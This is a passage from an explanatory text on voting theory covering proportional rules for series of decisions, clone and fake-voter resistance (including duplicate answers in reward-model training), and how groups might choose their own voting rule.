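*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) shows why the timing matters. Suppose 70 of 100 voters agree on all ten issues. The other 30 agree with each other on the first seven, but each wants something different on the last three. Under equal shares, the 70 buy the first seven decisions. The 30 still have all their money, but none of the remaining options has enough support among them to be affordable. The usual ways of completing the count give the last three decisions to the 70 as well,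 so the 30 win nothing.

Phragmén's rule guarantees them two. It satisfies *proportional justified representation*, which requires that if a share α of the voters agree on a share β of the issues, they get at least a share α × β of the decisions, rounded down. A decision counts if any member of the group approves it, so individual members can win fewer decisions than the group is guaranteed. Suppose two of four voters both approve option a on each of eight issues, but one also approves b and the other also approves c. If b and c win twice each, the pair has its four decisions, but each voter has won only two.

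A stronger axiom closes the loophole by requiring at least one member of the group to personally approve the full number of decisions. Proportional approval voting satisfies this axiom, but it requires everyone's votes on every issue before any issue is decided. No rule that decides one issue at a time can satisfy the axiom in every case.

### Saved votes, lotteries and turns

Under *storable votes*, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, each voter has a stock of votes and decides how many to cast on each issue. Suppose three members always oppose two others, and each member has two votes in total to use across two issues. If the three spread their votes evenly, the two can save all four of their votes for the second issue and win it 4–3. The three could prevent this by saving votes too, but then they risk losing the first issue.

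Unlike the rules above, storable votes let people show which issues matter most to them. They also require people to plan, and Lackner objects that a minority has to vote strategically to get its fair share. Laboratory experiments partly answer this objection. In those that Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey published in 2006, participants cast more votes on issues they valued more, and groups' total payoffs were close to what theory predicts, although individuals didn't follow the equilibrium strategies. In 2008 Casella, Palfrey and Raymond Riezman tested groups with a lasting minority, which won about as often as theory predicted, with little or no reduction in the group's total payoff.

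Lotteries need no planning. If the committee of ten draws one ballot at random for each of ten issues, the minority of four wins four issues on average. But it has a 17 percent chance of winning two or fewer, so lotteries suit long series of decisions better than short ones.

Voters can also take turns deciding. *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) points out that with m issues and n voters, each voter decides at least m/n issues, rounded down. Taking turns is strategyproof. Borodin and Lueger prove that it falls short of proportional justified representation by at most a constant number of decisions, which matters less as the series grows. But a voter deciding alone has no reason to look for an option that others like too.

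### Simulations and real ballots

Lackner simulated 10,000 series of 20 decisions by 20 voters, 14 in one cluster and six in another, with five new options for each decision. The simulations measured how often voters received their fair share and how equally influence was spread. Approval voting that ignores earlier decisions was among the three worst rules on both measures. A lottery was also among the worst three, which Lackner attributes to the short series.

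Chandak and colleagues ran 1,000 series of 50 decisions for each of several electorates. Approval voting necessarily gave the highest average satisfaction, and taking turns gave the lowest. But in two of the four types of electorate, the least satisfied quarter of voters approved almost none of the decisions made by approval voting.

They also used ballot records from 15 counties in California and Colorado, treating all the contests and measures on a ballot as one series. In Shasta County, California, series averaged 32 issues and 1,682 voters. Proportional approval voting spread satisfaction more equally than the actual winners did, with almost no loss in average satisfaction. However, the exercise gives a sheriff's election and a ballot measure equal weight, and few voters would accept their candidate for sheriff losing because their side had won elsewhere on the ballot.

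In the worst case the loss is much larger. Suppose ten of 100 voters always agree, the other 90 each want something different, and the group takes 1,000 decisions. Always siding with the ten produces 10,000 approvals. Proportional justified representation allows at most 1,900, because each of the 90 is entitled to ten decisions that nobody else likes. If everyone only has to win once, the total is 9,190. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) proves that, in general, the loss from the weakest guarantee vanishes as the series grows, while the loss from stronger guarantees can persist. But maximizing approvals in this example recreates the pizza problem, with 90 people losing all 1,000 decisions. A group would have to value total approvals very highly to regard any departure from that outcome as a loss.

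Voters also miss meetings. Suppose one of the five friends skips four dinners and the others agree each time. Under Perpetual Consensus, the absent friend returns with a weight of 5 while the others have 0, and so decides the next dinner alone. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that absences made Perpetual Consensus considerably less fair. Software that voted for absent members, based on their past votes, kept results about as fair as full attendance until members missed more than half the votes. Freezing the weights of absent members would be a simpler remedy.

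### Axioms for a whole series

Some axioms are less compelling as requirements on each separate decision when the same voters take many decisions. If blocs of six and four voters disagree on ten issues, a proportional method has to reject the Condorcet winner on four of them. It also has to give some votes more weight than others in a given decision, which violates anonymity for that decision, though it can still treat voters alike over the whole series.

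The unanimity axiom, by contrast, becomes more demanding. It now requires that no other series of decisions be better for some voters and worse for none. Chandak and colleagues show that equal shares and Phragmén's rule can both violate this requirement, while proportional approval voting always satisfies it. A board that knows its agenda for the year could therefore do better by settling the issues together than one at a time.

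The case for proportionality also depends on what the minority wants. Lackner assumes that every minority should have influence, except in high-stakes politics with extremist opinions. A group that gives a 20 percent bloc one decision in five should first decide which questions, such as members' basic rights, are not open to a vote.

### Free riders, agendas and contradictions

Majority rule on two options is strategyproof, but proportional rules create an incentive to *free-ride*, which means hiding support for an option that will win anyway. Suppose five friends all want to try a new Thai restaurant this week, and next week three will want French food and two Indian. If one of the two who prefer Indian food hides their support for the Thai restaurant, it still wins. Under Perpetual Consensus, the weight of each of its four declared supporters then drops to 3/4, while the fifth friend's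 weight rises to 2. The next week Indian food beats French by 2.75 to 2.25. If everyone had been honest, French food would have won 3–2.

Chandak and colleagues conclude, from an earlier theorem about dividing seats among parties, that no proportional rule for a series of decisions can be strategyproof. Borodin and Lueger call this a reasonable but unproven conjecture, and know of no rule that is both. They show that under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, lying never helps a voter on the current decision. Free-riding can help a voter only on later decisions, so it should be less of a problem in groups that can't foresee their next few issues.

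Whoever sets the agenda also gains power. With blocs of six and four voters, Perpetual Consensus gives the smaller bloc the second and fourth of every five decisions, so a chair from the larger bloc can put trivial questions there. The chair can also gain by splitting one issue into three votes or bundling three into one, because these rules count every decision equally. Under majority rule, the six would win however the chair arranged the issues.

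Separate decisions can also contradict each other, even under majority rule. Suppose one voter wants to cut taxes and raise spending, another to cut taxes and balance the budget, and a third to raise spending and balance the budget. Each of the three policies has a 2–1 majority, but the group can't carry out all three. Proportional rules can create contradictions in another way. If the larger bloc wants a swimming pool and a tax to pay for it, and the smaller bloc wants neither, giving each bloc one of the two decisions can mean that the pool is approved and the tax is rejected.

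Researchers have only partly solved this problem. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (2023) proves that Phragmén's rule keeps its guarantee under one class of constraints, which includes choosing a single option per issue, but fails even a weaker guarantee outside that class. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) obtains approximate guarantees for a restricted but broad class. Until better methods exist, a group can combine closely linked issues into packages, choose one package with an ordinary voting rule, and use the proportional method only for separate issues.

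## Duplicate options and fake voters

Every rule discussed so far, including the proportional ones, takes the lists of options and voters as given. Software can now write a hundred versions of a proposal in minutes and open accounts to vote for them, so a group that votes online needs to know how its rule responds when someone adds duplicate options or fake voters.

### What a copy does to the count

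Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Someone then adds B′, a slightly worse version of B, and every voter ranks it just below B. The 60 now rank the options A, B, B′, and the 40 rank them B, B′, A. Borda gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. A gets 120 points, all from the 60. B gets 60 points from the 60 and 80 from the 40, so it wins with 140, even though no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

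Smaller groups need more copies. If all voters rank the versions of B in the same order, B wins once the number of versions exceeds the ratio of A supporters to B supporters. A proposal that one voter in ten prefers can therefore win with ten versions. The trick fails if voters disagree about which version is best, because the versions then share the extra points, so each copy should be slightly worse than the original.

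Under plurality, unlike Borda, duplicating an option can hurt it. Suppose A has 60 supporters and B has 40. If a copy of A is added and A's supporters split evenly, B wins with 40 votes to 30 and 30. So a faction can gain by duplicating its own option under Borda and its opponent's under plurality.

Independence of clones, an axiom Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, requires that adding or removing a clone not change whether the winner comes from its group. If a winner with clones withdraws, one of those clones must therefore win.

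### Which rules are immune, and what it costs

*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) names IRV, ranked pairs and Schulze as the main rules for ranked ballots that satisfy independence of clones. When A's supporters split between A and a copy of A, IRV eliminates one of the two and passes its ballots to the other, which wins 60 to 40.

A Condorcet-consistent rule can still be vulnerable to duplicate options. Suppose 54 of 99 voters prefer B to A, and B comes in three versions. Among A's supporters and B's supporters alike, a third rank the versions B₁ B₂ B₃, a third B₂ B₃ B₁ and a third B₃ B₁ B₂. Each version then loses to another by 66 to 33, while A loses to all three by only 54 to 45. Maximin elects A, even though it loses every contest, because its worst defeat is the smallest. Approval voting is immune to duplicates if voters mark a clone exactly as they mark the original,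 but the Burr dilemma gives them a reason not to.

Clone immunity rules out every scoring rule. If second place earns s points for every point first place earns, B beats A in the Borda example whenever the ratio of B supporters to A supporters exceeds 1 − s. A large enough minority can therefore win this way if s is above 0, and if s is 0 the rule is plurality, which splits votes. By Young's theorem, a clone-proof rule that treats voters alike and options alike must therefore give up either reinforcement or continuity. IRV, ranked pairs and Schulze all give up reinforcement, and with four or more options they also violate participation.

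Immunity to duplicate options also conflicts with Maskin's argument for Borda, which is that ranking an option between x and y is evidence of a strong preference between them. When anyone can submit options, an attacker can create that evidence by submitting options that voters will rank between x and y. Borda is therefore easier to defend for a committee's short list of candidates than for an open call for proposals.

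### Near-copies

Delemazure found no perfect clones in 1,070 Scottish council elections, although parties often ran several candidates. In the average election, even the closest pair of candidates had another candidate ranked between them on 24 percent of the complete ballots.

Independence of clones guarantees nothing about near-clones, which almost all voters rank next to each other. A natural extension would require that when the winner withdraws, its clone or near-clone wins instead. No rule that reduces to majority vote with two options can always meet this requirement. Suppose k voters rank the options a b c, another k rank them c b a, and one ranks them a c b. Options b and c are perfect clones, and a and b are clones for everyone except the last voter. If a wins, b should win when a withdraws, but c beats b by one vote. If b wins, c should win when b withdraws, but a beats c by one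 vote. If c wins, b should win when c withdraws, but a beats b by one vote. The same conflict arises however large k is.

The immune rules still do better in practice. The table covers pairs of options that at most 20 percent of voters separate. It shows how often removing either option left the result unchanged, and a win that passes from the removed option to the other one counts as unchanged.

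| Rule | Scottish elections | Statements written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | 94% | 85% |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 83% |
| Borda | 84% | 71% |
| Plurality | 84% | 73% |

The second column comes from 2,581 votes in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarize their views. Perfect clones appeared in 36.5 percent of these votes, compared with 17.3 percent when Delemazure drew the rankings at random.

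### Two Dan Sullivans

Alaska's 2026 Senate race had a different kind of duplicate when Dan J. Sullivan, a Republican, ran against the Republican senator Dan S. Sullivan. The Division of Elections barred the challenger in mid-June, as Ruskin (2026) reported in *Alaska Elections Division makes it official, says Dan J. Sullivan can’t run*. Two weeks later the state's highest court let him run, according to CBS News' *Man with same name as Alaska Sen. Dan Sullivan can appear* (2026). Officials then struggled over how to list the two men. ABC News' *2nd Dan Sullivan makes the cut for Alaska Senate general election* (2026) reports that the challenger advanced from the August primary, so both names were on the November ballot under IRV. Democrats won the seat. Political Wire's *Alaskans Opt to Stick with Ranked Choice Voting* (2026) quotes NBC News on the controversy over a "potential spoiler candidate",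 which grew in the last weeks before Alaskans voted against repealing IRV.

IRV's immunity to clones did not cover this case, because the axiom assumes that voters know which option is which and rank the clones next to each other. Suppose 52 of 100 voters want the senator and 48 want the Democrat, but five of the 52 mark the wrong Sullivan and rank nobody else. IRV eliminates the namesake, those five ballots have no next choice, and the Democrat wins by 48 to 47. If the five had ranked the other Sullivan second, the senator would have won by 52 to 48. A Condorcet rule would also elect the Democrat, because the ballots put the Democrat ahead.

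The ballots also don't show which Sullivan a voter meant to choose, so they can't be used to measure how much confusion there was. The remedy is a better ballot design. Alaska first planned to tell the men apart by middle initial (Rowe, 2026, *Alaska ballot to list two Dan Sullivans identified by middle initial*), but that helps only voters who know the senator's initial. An online vote has the same weakness if anyone can submit a proposal with a title similar to that of a popular one.

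### When a model writes the options

Companies that train language models usually ask people to compare pairs of answers. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the company then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The answers are in effect the options in an election, and the people comparing them are the voters.

Near-copies are common in this setting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model tends to repeat a few kinds of answer in different words, order or length. The number of versions of an answer in the sample depends on how the company drew and filtered it, and gives little information about what people prefer. Exact copies are easy to merge, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

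The copies matter because standard reward learning ranks answers much as Borda does, by how often each beats the others on average. Suppose people prefer answer X to Y 60 percent of the time, X to Z 70 percent and Y to Z 80 percent. X's average is 65 percent and Y's is 60, so X scores highest. If the sample instead contains three paraphrases of Z, the worst answer, X's average is 67.5 percent and Y's is 70, so Y scores highest.

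*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method has this flaw and proposes a remedy. Each answer becomes a point in space, with similar answers close together, and its weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other answer in the sample. Near-copies then divide one region between them. In the paper's illustration, three answers have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and its copy have 0.42 between them. If X, Y and Z started with equal weights and three paraphrases shared Z's weight, X would lead again.

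For any tolerance, however small, a new answer that is close enough to an existing one is guaranteed to get almost the same score and to change no existing score by more than that tolerance. The proof assumes that people's judgments change gradually across the space of answers, and that the data reflect the true preference rate for every pair.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic that the standard method ranked highest from romance to art, but barely changed the reweighted scores. The test used one prompt and simulated readers, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often copies cause trouble in practice.

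The remedy also depends on how similarity is measured, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be treated as similar even though they mean opposite things. An eccentric answer with no near neighbors gets a large weight, so beating it counts for more. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, and that choice can change the scores.

### Why a fake-proof rule can hardly listen to voters

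Fake voters are called *sybils* in computer science. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or about one person for every 90 agents. Moltbook allows software accounts by design, so this is evidence of how easily one person can run many accounts, not of fraud in any survey or public consultation.

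A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody gains by casting extra ballots under invented identities. Majority rule fails, since a voter on the losing side can add ballots until that side wins. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) found all the rules that are false-name-proof, satisfy participation, and treat all voters alike and all options alike. Each of these rules picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and elects the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree.

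Suppose there are only two options, A and B. By participation, another vote for A cannot lower A's chance of winning. If A already has a vote, another one cannot raise that chance either, because an A supporter could then gain by voting again under a false name. The same holds for B, so once each option has at least one vote, further votes change nothing. A result of 100 to 1 must therefore be treated like 1 to 1, and because the rule treats the options equally, both are decided by a coin toss.

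Weakening false-name-proofness helps little. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, forbid only gains from repeating the same ballot, but still find that no deterministic rule can also satisfy participation and treat options alike. They also describe an earlier result about choosing a set of items when voters' opinions of one item don't depend on the others. In that setting, some strategyproof rules resist repeated ballots, but they must require either one vote or unanimous support for each item to pass.

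### Making each extra ballot expensive

Conitzer's result assumes that extra ballots are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) suppose that each one costs c, as a fraction of what winning is worth to a voter. If both options have votes, the best rule elects the leader with probability ½ plus c times its lead in votes, up to 1. With c = 0.15, an option leading 3–1 wins 80 percent of the time. One more fake ballot raises an option's chance by at most 0.15, so the voter gains no more than the ballot costs.

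The rule leaves the outcome to chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c) votes. Such narrow leads become rare as the electorate grows, so the rule almost always elects the majority's choice. But c falls as the stakes rise. If an account costs $1 and the decision is worth $10,000 to one voter, the rule leaves any lead under 5,000 votes to chance.

Groups can also share the cost of fake ballots. In a 2–2 tie with c = 0.15, two supporters of A can split the price of one fake ballot, so each pays 0.075 for a gain of 0.15. A rule that resists such deals is much worse at electing the majority's choice. With c = 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of voters preferring A, it elects the minority's choice at least 40 percent of the time in very large electorates.

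Fake accounts may cost an attacker less than they appear to, because one phone number can verify several accounts, as Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identity Amortization*. If a number costs a dollar, serves five accounts, and each account costs another ten cents, an account costs 30 cents instead of $1.10. Using published prices, they found that estimates that assume one number per account overstate an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A low enough cap on accounts per number removes the discount without charging more to people with one account, whereas raising the price can fall hardest on honest participants.

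### Verified identities and random samples

Checking that each voter is a different real person prevents fake voters, if the check works. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out software, are becoming less effective as AI improves. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) adds that a check made only when someone opens an account gives limited protection afterwards. It proposes repeated, timed tasks instead, so that keeping ten accounts active takes ten times the human effort of keeping one active. Honest voters would also have to do these tasks.

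Official identity checks protect better against fake voters but cover fewer people. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) discusses voting with the European Union's digital identity wallet, which is still in development, covers only EU citizens and relies on recognized authorities. The alternative, *proof of personhood*, is not widely used. Existing members vouch for newcomers, or people attend a verification event in person.

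A group can instead draw a random sample of its members and check only them. Sampling also removes the advantage that fakes gain in open votes by always turning up. If a list of 100 names includes ten fakes and a fifth of the 90 real people vote, the fakes cast 10 of 28 ballots, or 36 percent. In a random sample where everyone responds, they would cast about 10 percent, and checking the sample could remove most of those.

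### Tolerating some fakes

When a group can't keep out every fake voter, the voting rule can favor the status quo. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) do this in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* by adding imaginary votes for the status quo before counting. They want to ensure that fake voters can never force a change that most real members oppose, and that real members can always make a change if all those who vote support it.

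If 60 real people and all ten fakes on the same list of 100 names vote, there are 70 ballots. Adding 40 votes for the status quo means that a change needs at least 56 of the 70. Even if all ten fakes support the change, it needs 46 real votes, which is a majority of the 90 real members. The 60 real voters can pass a change they all support, even if every fake opposes it.

Both guarantees are possible only if three times the share of fakes on the list plus twice the share of real people who stay home is less than 1. With full turnout, fakes must make up less than a third of the list. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can do better unless something is known about the people who stay home. If they hold the same views as those who vote, their share is added once instead of twice.

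The method tolerates fewer fake voters when turnout is low. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where 7.5 percent of about 64,000 eligible people voted. At that turnout, the method works only if fewer than about 4 percent of the names are fake, even if the people who vote are typical. The method also doesn't treat options equally, so it is better suited to constitutional amendments, where keeping the old text is usually tolerable, than to a choice among new proposals.

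## Using a rule to choose the rule

If members of a group vote on whether to change its voting rule, they need a rule for counting that vote. They could vote on that rule too, and so on without end. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, credit the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock with first raising this problem, in a 1962 book on constitutions.

### Rules that choose themselves

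One way to stop the regress is to find a rule that would win if the group used it to choose its own rule. Suppose voters know the options and care only about which one wins. Each voter then ranks the rules by the options they would elect. A rule is *self-selective* if it chooses itself whatever the voters' preferences and whichever rules it competes against. Voters are indifferent between rules that elect the same option, so a rule counts as choosing itself if it wins under at least one way of ordering the tied rules on the ballots.

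Choosing itself on a single profile proves little about a rule. In the 55-voter profile with five different winners, plurality elects A, the two-round runoff B, IRV C, Borda D and any Condorcet-consistent rule E. Each voter, judging the rules by their winners, therefore ranks the five rules in the same order as the five options. The ballots have the same pattern as before, so each rule chooses itself and the disagreement remains. Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives a 19-voter profile on which four rules each choose themselves in the same way.

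The result also depends on which rules are on the ballot. If the 55 voters choose only between plurality and IRV, they prefer C to A by 37 to 18, so even plurality elects IRV. Rules that elect the same option act as clones. If Copeland and maximin are both on the ballot with the other four rules, and every voter lists Copeland just ahead of maximin, Borda gives Copeland 189 points and itself 163. Borda elects itself only if the voters divide almost evenly over which of the two to list first, in which case it gets 163 points and they get 162 and 161.

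### Koray's theorem

Koray (2000) proved in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* that with three or more options, the only neutral and unanimous rules that always choose themselves are dictatorships.

The first step of the proof shows that a winner must still win when losing options are removed. Suppose a rule elects x. Take any smaller set of options that includes x, and for each other option in the set, find a rival rule that elects it. Voters rank the original rule and its rivals exactly as they rank the options in the smaller set. The original rule has to choose itself, so by neutrality it must also elect x from the smaller set.

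Suppose there are three voters and the rule elects A from the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB. If B withdraws, A must still win, although two of the three voters prefer C. The first voter can therefore overrule the other two on A against C and, by neutrality, on any other pair. Now suppose the third voter could also overrule the other two, and the ballots are CAB, CBA and BCA. Only the first voter prefers A to B, so A beats B. Only the third prefers B to C, so B beats C. Everyone prefers C to A, so C beats A. Whichever option the rule elects from all three would then lose if one of the others withdrew, which violates the requirement that the winner still win when a losing option withdraws. The same argument applies to the second voter, so the first voter always decides. For larger electorates, the head-to-head results form a collective ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, so Arrow's theorem implies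 a dictator.

### Fewer rivals or fewer profiles

The theorem compares a rule with every possible rival, including dictatorships. Koray and Slinko show that Borda can lose to a dictatorship. Suppose two voters rank five options in the order a b c d e and a third ranks them e b c d a. Borda elects b with 9 points to 8 for a. A dictatorship of the first voter elects a, which two of the three voters prefer to b. If the group uses Borda to choose between the two rules, the dictatorship wins.

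Koray and Slinko therefore exclude rivals that ever elect an option when everyone prefers the same other option. This adds only one kind of self-selective rule, which elects the designated voter's least favorite eligible option. They point out that it gives nobody an unfair advantage, but it puts one person at a large disadvantage. If that person were one of the 18 who rank A first in the 55-voter profile, the rule would elect B. The theorem requires enough rivals to elect any eligible option, so it may not apply to a group choosing from a short list of familiar rules. But whether a rule is self-selective may then depend on who wrote the list.

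Limiting the possible profiles works better. If every profile has a Condorcet winner, a Condorcet-consistent rule always chooses itself, because a majority prefers its winner to any other option. Nearly all recorded public elections have had a Condorcet winner. The argument fails in a cycle, because some rival rule always elects an option that a majority prefers to the winner. It also gives no reason to choose one Condorcet-consistent rule over another, and it assumes that voters already know the options.

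### Rules that survive votes to change them

Barbera and Jackson study voters who judge rules before they know the issues. Each future issue is a proposal to change the status quo, and a rule is a quota, the number of votes a change needs to pass. Voters know only how likely they are to favor a change, and they prefer the quota that gives them the best chance of getting their way. A quota is *self-stable* if no proposal to replace it with another quota would get the number of votes it requires.

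If an odd number of voters are all equally likely to favor change, simple majority is the only self-stable quota. This holds even if each favors change only 1 percent of the time. Whenever a vote is split, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, so everyone wants the larger side to win.

Differences between voters can make majority rule unstable. Suppose four of ten voters favor change 1 percent of the time and the other six favor it 99 percent of the time. The four most prefer a quota of 8 votes, and the six most prefer a quota of 4. Under majority rule, the six have enough votes to lower the quota to 4. Only quotas of 7 and 8 are self-stable, meaning that no alternative quota gets enough votes to replace them.

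Some groups have no self-stable quota. In one example with five voters, three prefer a quota of 2, the fourth prefers 3 and the fifth prefers 4. The last two voters can raise a quota of 2 to 3, but the first three can then lower it back to 2. Four voters would lower a quota of 4, and all five would change a quota of 1 or 5.

To keep a voting rule stable, Barbera and Jackson propose a separate quota for changing it. Majority rule for ordinary decisions is stable in every group if changing the rule requires unanimity. A two-thirds quota isn't always enough. If 11 of 16 voters favor change on 99 percent of ordinary decisions and the other five on 1 percent, the 11 want a quota below a majority for those decisions. They make up just over two thirds of the group, so they can change the rule. A separate quota also fails if it is too easy to meet. California once required a two-thirds vote for school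 bonds but only a simple majority to change that requirement. In 2000, a measure to lower the bond threshold to 55 percent passed with 53.4 percent of the vote.

Quotas treat all voters alike. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) also allows rules that don't, so members can vote to give some people more power. In one version of the model, each voter is equally likely to favor or oppose any proposal, and indifferent voters may vote either way. Among rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and unanimous votes prevail, only a dictatorship is then certain not to be voted out. For example, three voters under majority rule each get their way 75 percent of the time. Someone proposes a new rule that lets either of the first two pass any motion alone and ignores the third voter's ballot. The first two would still get their way 75 percent of the time,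 so they are indifferent and may vote for the change, and their two votes are enough to pass it.

Majority rule among three voters survives if indifferent voters support the existing rule. In larger groups, Gafni then finds only three kinds of rule that survive whatever beliefs the voters share about future issues:

- a dictatorship;
- majority vote among three fixed members;
- a rule under which one member has a veto but needs a partner from a given list to pass anything.

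Every rule in this class survives under at least one belief that voters could share, so stability depends heavily on what voters expect. With four or five voters, more rules also survive if voters look ahead and reject a change that would lead to a worse one later.

Requiring unanimity for amendments protects majority rule in Gafni's model too, if the number of voters is odd. But Gafni doubts that a separate amendment rule offers much protection in practice, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers can make it ineffective. Unanimity also lets one member block the reform of a bad rule indefinitely.

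### Voting on axioms

Members can also vote on principles and derive the rule from them. In Schmidtlein's Voting by Axioms, the group ranks axioms, or sets of axioms, by importance. For each profile, the procedure goes down the list until it finds an entry that allows only one result, and returns that result. If Condorcet-consistency comes first, followed by the axioms that characterize Borda, the first entry determines the result whenever there is a Condorcet winner, and the second determines it otherwise. Every result can be justified by the axioms that determined it, and incompatible axioms can each determine the result for some profiles.

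However, this list produces Black's rule, which violates reinforcement, one of the axioms that characterize Borda. In a cycle, the group would justify the winner with an axiom that its rule violates. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. They show that it can't occur if every axiom on the list only specifies which results are acceptable on which profiles, as Condorcet-consistency does. It can occur with axioms about a rule's behavior as a whole, such as reinforcement. The regress also returns if members rank the axioms differently, because they need a rule to combine their lists.

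### Choosing the most consistent rule

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, let the ballots choose the rule. Their method, *Aggregation by Consistency*, has four steps:

1. List the candidate rules, all of which must treat voters alike and options alike.
2. Assign each voter at random to one of two groups, and apply every rule to each group separately.
3. For each rule, count the pairs of options that the two resulting rankings put in opposite orders, and add half a point for each pair that is tied in either ranking.
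4. Repeat with new random splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average count.

The idea resembles a peer-review experiment that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, ran in 2014 and 2021. Two panels reviewed the same papers and disagreed on more than half of the accepted ones. Step 3 penalizes ties because a rule that tied every option would otherwise be perfectly consistent.

Suppose the method is choosing between plurality and antiplurality, and a third of the voters have each of the rankings ABC, ACB and BCA. Each option has the same number of last places, so any lead under antiplurality in one half of the voters is reversed in the other. The average number of disagreements between the halves is therefore at least 1.5 across the 3 pairs of options. Under plurality, A has twice as many first choices as B, and C has none, so two halves of a large electorate nearly always agree,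 and the method picks plurality.

Berker and colleagues propose axioms for methods that pick voting rules. *Reversal symmetry* requires a method to switch to the opposite scoring rule, such as from plurality to antiplurality, when every voter reverses their ranking. A second axiom requires the method to pick plurality when the lower places are evenly shuffled, so that only first choices carry information. Aggregation by Consistency satisfies both. Methods that pick the rule with the highest total utility always violate the second, because every scoring rule gives the same ranking on such a profile and therefore the same utility.

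A third axiom, modeled on reinforcement, requires that a method that picks the same rule for two separate electorates also pick it for the combined one. Aggregation by Consistency violates this axiom, and Berker and colleagues prove that no method that treats voters alike can satisfy all three. They consider this a small loss, because a rule that suits two different electorates may not suit the two combined.

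If every candidate rule is Condorcet-consistent, the overall procedure is too, whatever method picks the rule. Monotonicity does not always carry over in this way, because extra support for an option can change which rule the method picks, and the new rule may rank that option lower. No method that treats voters alike and satisfies reversal symmetry can guarantee that this never happens, though Berker and colleagues found such cases rare in simulated and real data.

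The experiments mostly used ten random splits. In simulations with a true ranking, 100 voters each ranked ten of 100 items with random errors. Rules that were more consistent also came closer to the true ranking, and the rule designed for that kind of error did best on both measures.

On reviewers' scores for 119 telescope proposals, the method favored ranking by average score, which had a disagreement of 0.364 on a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (opposite rankings). Ranking by highest score had a disagreement of 0.409, and ranking by lowest score had 0.444. In 21 of the 25 American IRV elections tested, at least one rule had no disagreement, but it was not always the same rule, and IRV was sometimes the least consistent.

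### Consistent results can be wrong

A rule can be consistent and still give bad answers. For example, ranking options from the lowest Borda score to the highest treats all voters equally and all options equally, and is exactly as consistent as Borda. The method therefore relies on someone removing such rules from the list first.

A consistency test can also favor a poor rule from a respectable list. For single-winner elections, Berker and colleagues suggest splitting the voters into two groups and checking whether the same option wins in both. In the 55-voter profile, plurality elects A outright in both groups in about 54 percent of random splits. E beats D by only one vote, and a one-vote lead can't be divided into a lead in both groups, so E is never the Condorcet winner in both. By this test, plurality is more consistent than any Condorcet-consistent rule, although most voters rank A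 last.

Berker and colleagues reply that groups can consider only rules with the properties they want, and that consistency correlated with accuracy in their simulations. The simulation result is good evidence for tasks such as judging proposals, where reviewers try to assess the same thing, but it has little bearing on elections in which voters want different outcomes.

Voters could also exploit the method, because their ballots affect both the rule and the result. Berker and colleagues acknowledge that they treat rankings as fixed, and they call for research on strategic voting. They argue that a formal method makes it harder for a powerful person, such as an incumbent, to switch to a more favorable rule. This protection works only if the group fixes the list of rules to choose from before anyone sees the ballots. Applying the method to old ballots and using the chosen rule in later votes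 would leave less room for manipulation, but the old ballots may reflect strategies suited to the old rule.

### Where the regress can stop

The regress matters only if the rules the members are willing to use for the vote would pick different winners. If a majority ranks one voting rule first, plurality, the two-round runoff, IRV and every Condorcet-consistent rule will choose it, though Borda may not. The 2010 poll of specialists used approval voting to choose among voting rules, and approval voting won, but other ways of analyzing the ballots gave the same winner.

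Such agreement is unlikely if members judge rules only by which option would win, since a vote on rules then repeats the vote on options. It is more likely if they vote before they know the options, or if they care about the rules themselves. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy on voters who care about the rules and might object to dictatorship on ethical grounds even if it would benefit them.

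A regress can also end because members accept a procedure without voting on it. Most groups already have a constitution or bylaws with a procedure for changing the rules, and members who accept those need no further vote to justify them. But even unanimous acceptance can rest on a mistake. Nakada and colleagues describe a group in which some members want to approve an amendment and the rest want to reject it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it. Both sides support a two-thirds rule because each expects to win, but the first count will show that at least one of them was wrong.

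## Choosing the rule behind an AI system's shared behavior

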